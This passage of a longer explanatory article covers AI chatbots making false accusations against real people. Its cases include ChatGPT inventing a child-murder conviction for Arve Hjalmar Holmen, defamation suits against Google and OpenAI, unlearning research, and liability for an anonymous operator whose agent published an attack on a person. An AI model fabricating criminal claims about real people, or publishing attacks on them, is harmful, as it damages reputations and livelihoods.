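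ChatGPT got a few details right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb calls the real age gap between them eerily similar to the one in the answer. ChatGPT might have learned his home town from a page in its training data. It might also have guessed, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a story about a murderous father needs a number of children. noyb doesn't report asking ChatGPT about invented Norwegians for comparison.

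noyb treats the conviction as a hallucination, and it very probably was one, because nobody has pointed to an earlier page that accused Holmen. So this was not laundering, and that affects the remedy. If a model has learned an accusation from documents, the developer can look for those documents and retrain without them. If the model made the accusation up, deleting documents may achieve nothing, since the cause is a general tendency to complete an unfamiliar name with a familiar kind of story.

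noyb complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Norway also applies, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model, and to restrict the company's use of Holmen's data in the meantime. It also suggested a fine.

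Holmen had already complained to OpenAI, which sent him a template reply. OpenAI said publicly that it had since updated that version of ChatGPT, according to DLN News (2025). The newer version searches the web when someone asks about a person, and it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. A couple of later searches for his name still produced false details, though none about killing his children.

Datatilsynet, Norway's regulator, seems to have published no decision as of December 2026. The longest part of the complaint is about jurisdiction rather than accuracy. It argues that OpenAI's American company controls the model, and that Datatilsynet can therefore act without leaving the case to the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. The regulators may have to settle that before anyone considers what OpenAI must delete.

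### What each remedy leaves behind

If the post about Odile Trask were taken down, the reworded versions would stay online, and existing corpora and models would keep whatever they already held. Removal is still worth requesting because later crawls can't collect a deleted page. Holmen had almost nothing to take down, since the only known copy was his own saved conversation, whose link still existed when noyb filed the complaint.

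Adding retrieval changes what the model reads before it answers. This seems to have worked for Holmen, probably with help from the publicity, since a search for his name now finds articles explaining that the story is false. But those articles also connect his name with child murder. Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the old answer could return if somebody used the same model with search off. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) makes a similar point about data that may remain inside the system.

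Retrieval can also go wrong by itself. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that he says the Wikipedia article did not say that. The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison to get a confession. The model may have confused the two men, much as Copilot confused a German court reporter with the criminals he wrote about.

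Blocking a false claim hides it from users but doesn't remove it from the model. In an earlier case, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct the data but could block it on certain prompts. Blocking a whole name also hides true information and affects everyone who shares the name. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off any reply that contained certain names, including that of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted briber. It did the same for "David Mayer", a name many people share, which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake.

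Blocking particular wording has the opposite weakness, because the model can still produce a different accusation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot was spreading lies about him. His lawsuit lists 22 false answers from August to October 2025, after several more warnings. They include a rape accusation, an invented ex-wife and a guilty plea for shooting a man in the leg. A list of blocked sentences would not have covered all of these. Google does not claim the answers are true, but it is unclear what it had tried to block.

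Retraining without the false documents is the most thorough and most expensive remedy for a claim the model has learned. It fails if the developer misses a reworded copy, and it doesn't change older versions of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For an invented claim like the one about Holmen, a better remedy would be to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it has no information about a person. That would help everyone in his position, though it couldn't guarantee a correct answer about any one of them.

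### Whether unlearning deletes a fact

Developers would prefer to repair a finished model. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct statements can fix direct answers but leave related decisions wrong, as happened in the experiments with false capitals. Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and keep everything else. One common method makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on ordinary text so that it doesn't get worse at other things.

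*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes facts from a model. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the others, which nobody could work out from the retraining facts. If unlearning had removed the facts, accuracy on the others should have stayed low. For information learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, because the facts were still in the weights and a little related training made them accessible again.

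Even routine compression can bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models with each weight stored less precisely, a common way to run models on cheaper hardware. Models that had undergone unlearning with methods designed to protect their other abilities kept, on average, 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after it.

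Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new model to imitate it (distillation). The new model copied the original's behaviour but not the knowledge that unlearning had left hidden, and was much harder to retrain on that knowledge. But training a new model takes far more work than adjusting an existing one, and no company is likely to do it for every complaint.

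So the usual methods mostly hide facts rather than remove them. That may be enough for Trask if she only needs a chatbot not to mention the accusation to parents. But she would depend on the developer to check again after each round of training, and a claim hidden in an open-weight model could return whenever someone runs a compressed copy. None of these studies tried to remove a false accusation against a private person, and a single, weakly learned claim might be easier to delete than the well-known facts they used.

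### Accuracy, erasure and libel

The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about them, but lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights contain such data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, which would limit these rights to a model's inputs and outputs. In December of that year, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, decided that the answer depends on the model.

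If Hamburg is right, a reliable block might satisfy the law. noyb disagrees, arguing that the duty of accuracy covers data a company keeps internally as well as data it shows to users. Holmen's case is awkward for that argument, because the false conviction may not have existed in the model until he asked his question. On either view, the answer itself was false personal data.

Accuracy rules also work poorly for slanted claims, because every sentence in a slanted summary might be true. For example, a lawyer writing in The Texas Lawbook asked Meta's Llama about an old case and got a summary of the allegations against a client, with the same slant as the press coverage.

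Defamation law depends more on who read the claim and what happened next. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a reporter asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it invented financial misconduct by Mark Walters, a radio host. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame* notes that ChatGPT had warned several times that it couldn't open the document. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The reporter had not believed the answer, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

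Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company that sued Google, has a stronger case. It can point to customers who left, including one who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading on Google that the company was facing a lawsuit. It also appears not to be a public figure, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In the United States, public figures must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

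The latest result in that case came in January 2026, when a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The company suing Google wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the answer was libellous.

Complaining to the company helps in court even when it doesn't fix the answer, because a company that repeats a claim after a warning can't easily say it didn't know. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the story about Wolf River was still appearing in November 2025, after Google had said it was fixed. Keene says Google apologised to him privately in 2025, but the claim that he had been given a life sentence appeared in an Overview again in June 2026. In July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's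 case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026), and in September another judge let part of Keene's case go ahead. Neither judge has decided whether Google is liable.

According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google's main defence in Keene's case is that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking an Overview as fact. A Munich court rejected a similar defence on 28 May 2026, in a case about Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams. The court found that an Overview is "a self-contained statement", according to Connor's report for the broadcaster DW. It held Google directly responsible, partly because the text drew on several pages and made connections that none of them contained. Under that reasoning, a company could not escape responsibility for a laundered claim by pointing to the pages its model had read. But the ruling is a temporary injunction (UTS, 2026), and Google said it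 would appeal.

### Who could be liable when the operator is anonymous

The person who ran MJ Rathbun has never given their name in public. *The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, uses the attack on Shambaugh to distinguish content responsibility, where somebody answers for a particular harmful statement, from system responsibility, where somebody answers for building or running a system that can produce one. HIIG suggests that system responsibility may work better when no human decided what the agent would write. Those responsible could include whoever trained the model, deployed the agent or designed the place where it publishes.

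At publication (step 1), this would make it easier to hold an operator liable, because nobody would have to prove that the operator ordered the attack. It wouldn't help anyone find the operator. Once a regulator has a name, though, a private individual can still be fined. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines private individual for credit check* describes an October 2026 decision to fine someone for publishing personal data without a legal basis.

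Until somebody identifies the operator, the website's host is the most practical target. In the EU, a host that ignores a proper notice about illegal content can lose its protection from liability, but American law protects hosts from most claims over what their users post. The model's developer and the makers of OpenClaw could also be sued, though such claims are untested. HIIG counts OpenClaw agents among the general-purpose models whose providers must assess systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. This seems too broad, because OpenClaw is software that runs other companies' models, and the duty applies only to the most capable models.

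The operator's anonymity matters less from step 2 onwards. A directory that rewords an accusation and publishes it under its own name can be liable for repeating it, and the directory usually has an address. At retrieval (step 3), the company behind the chatbot is easy to identify, and the lawsuits against Google are testing how far such a company is liable.

Inclusion and learning (steps 4 and 5) are the hardest to fit into defamation law, because adding a page to a corpus or adjusting a model's weights doesn't communicate anything to a reader. Data protection law might still apply to the developer at both steps, depending on how regulators settle the argument about weights.

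Several parties may be liable together when a false claim is republished (step 6). Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a hypothetical case in which a reporter prints a chatbot's false claim about a football player, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. The reporter and the newspaper would probably find it hard to blame the chatbot if neither had checked the claim.

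HIIG worries that the law focuses on one identifiable event, whereas this kind of harm builds up as others repeat and recombine a claim. That worry is justified, because Trask could win against the directory and still lose pupils if a chatbot repeated the claim from the review sites to their parents.

### What to do, and what to keep

Someone in Trask's position should save evidence before complaining, because a host may delete the logs along with the post. A dated copy in a public web archive is more convincing than a screenshot, but it leaves another copy of the accusation online. A lawyer or another independent witness can record the page privately instead. Speed also matters, because many American states allow only a year to sue for libel.

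| Step | What the person can do | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication | Ask the host to remove the post and preserve its logs. Ask a court to order the operator's name if the harm justifies the cost. | The whole page with its address and date, the account name, and any message from the agent or its operator |
| 2. Copying | Write to each site with proof, and ask for a visible correction so that later copiers see it. | Each version with its date, any mistakes the versions share, and all replies |
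| 3. Retrieval | Report the answer to the company. Publish a short, factual page that a search can find. | The exact question, the full answer, its links, the time, the product, and whether search was on |
| 4. Inclusion | Search open corpora for the name. In Europe, ask the developer what data it holds and object to its use. | Matching documents with their addresses, and the developer's reply |
| 5. Learning | Ask open questions with search off, many times, and ask the same about invented people. Ask the developer to repair the model and to show its tests. | Every answer, including the harmless ones, and the model's version |
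| 6. Republication | Ask the editor for a correction and for the record of what the chatbot was asked. | The article as first published, and the correspondence |

Trask should also keep proof of any loss in the file. Wolf River can name the customer, date and value of a cancelled contract, while Walters could show no loss. If a parent cancels lessons or a tuning because of something a chatbot wrote, Trask should ask for the reason in writing.

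Testing a chatbot carries a small risk of adding the accusation to the data used to train later models. noyb points out that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default, so Trask should switch that setting off before she types her name next to the accusation.

She also shouldn't rely on what a chatbot tells her about itself. Google's AI was the source of Starbuck's figure for how many people saw the false claims, 2,843,917, and of his allegation that Google had deliberately biased it against him. But a chatbot doesn't normally have access to a count of its other conversations, and this one had just made up a criminal record for Starbuck. Still, the judge would not rule out, before any evidence had been exchanged, that the AI could understand its own programming, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).
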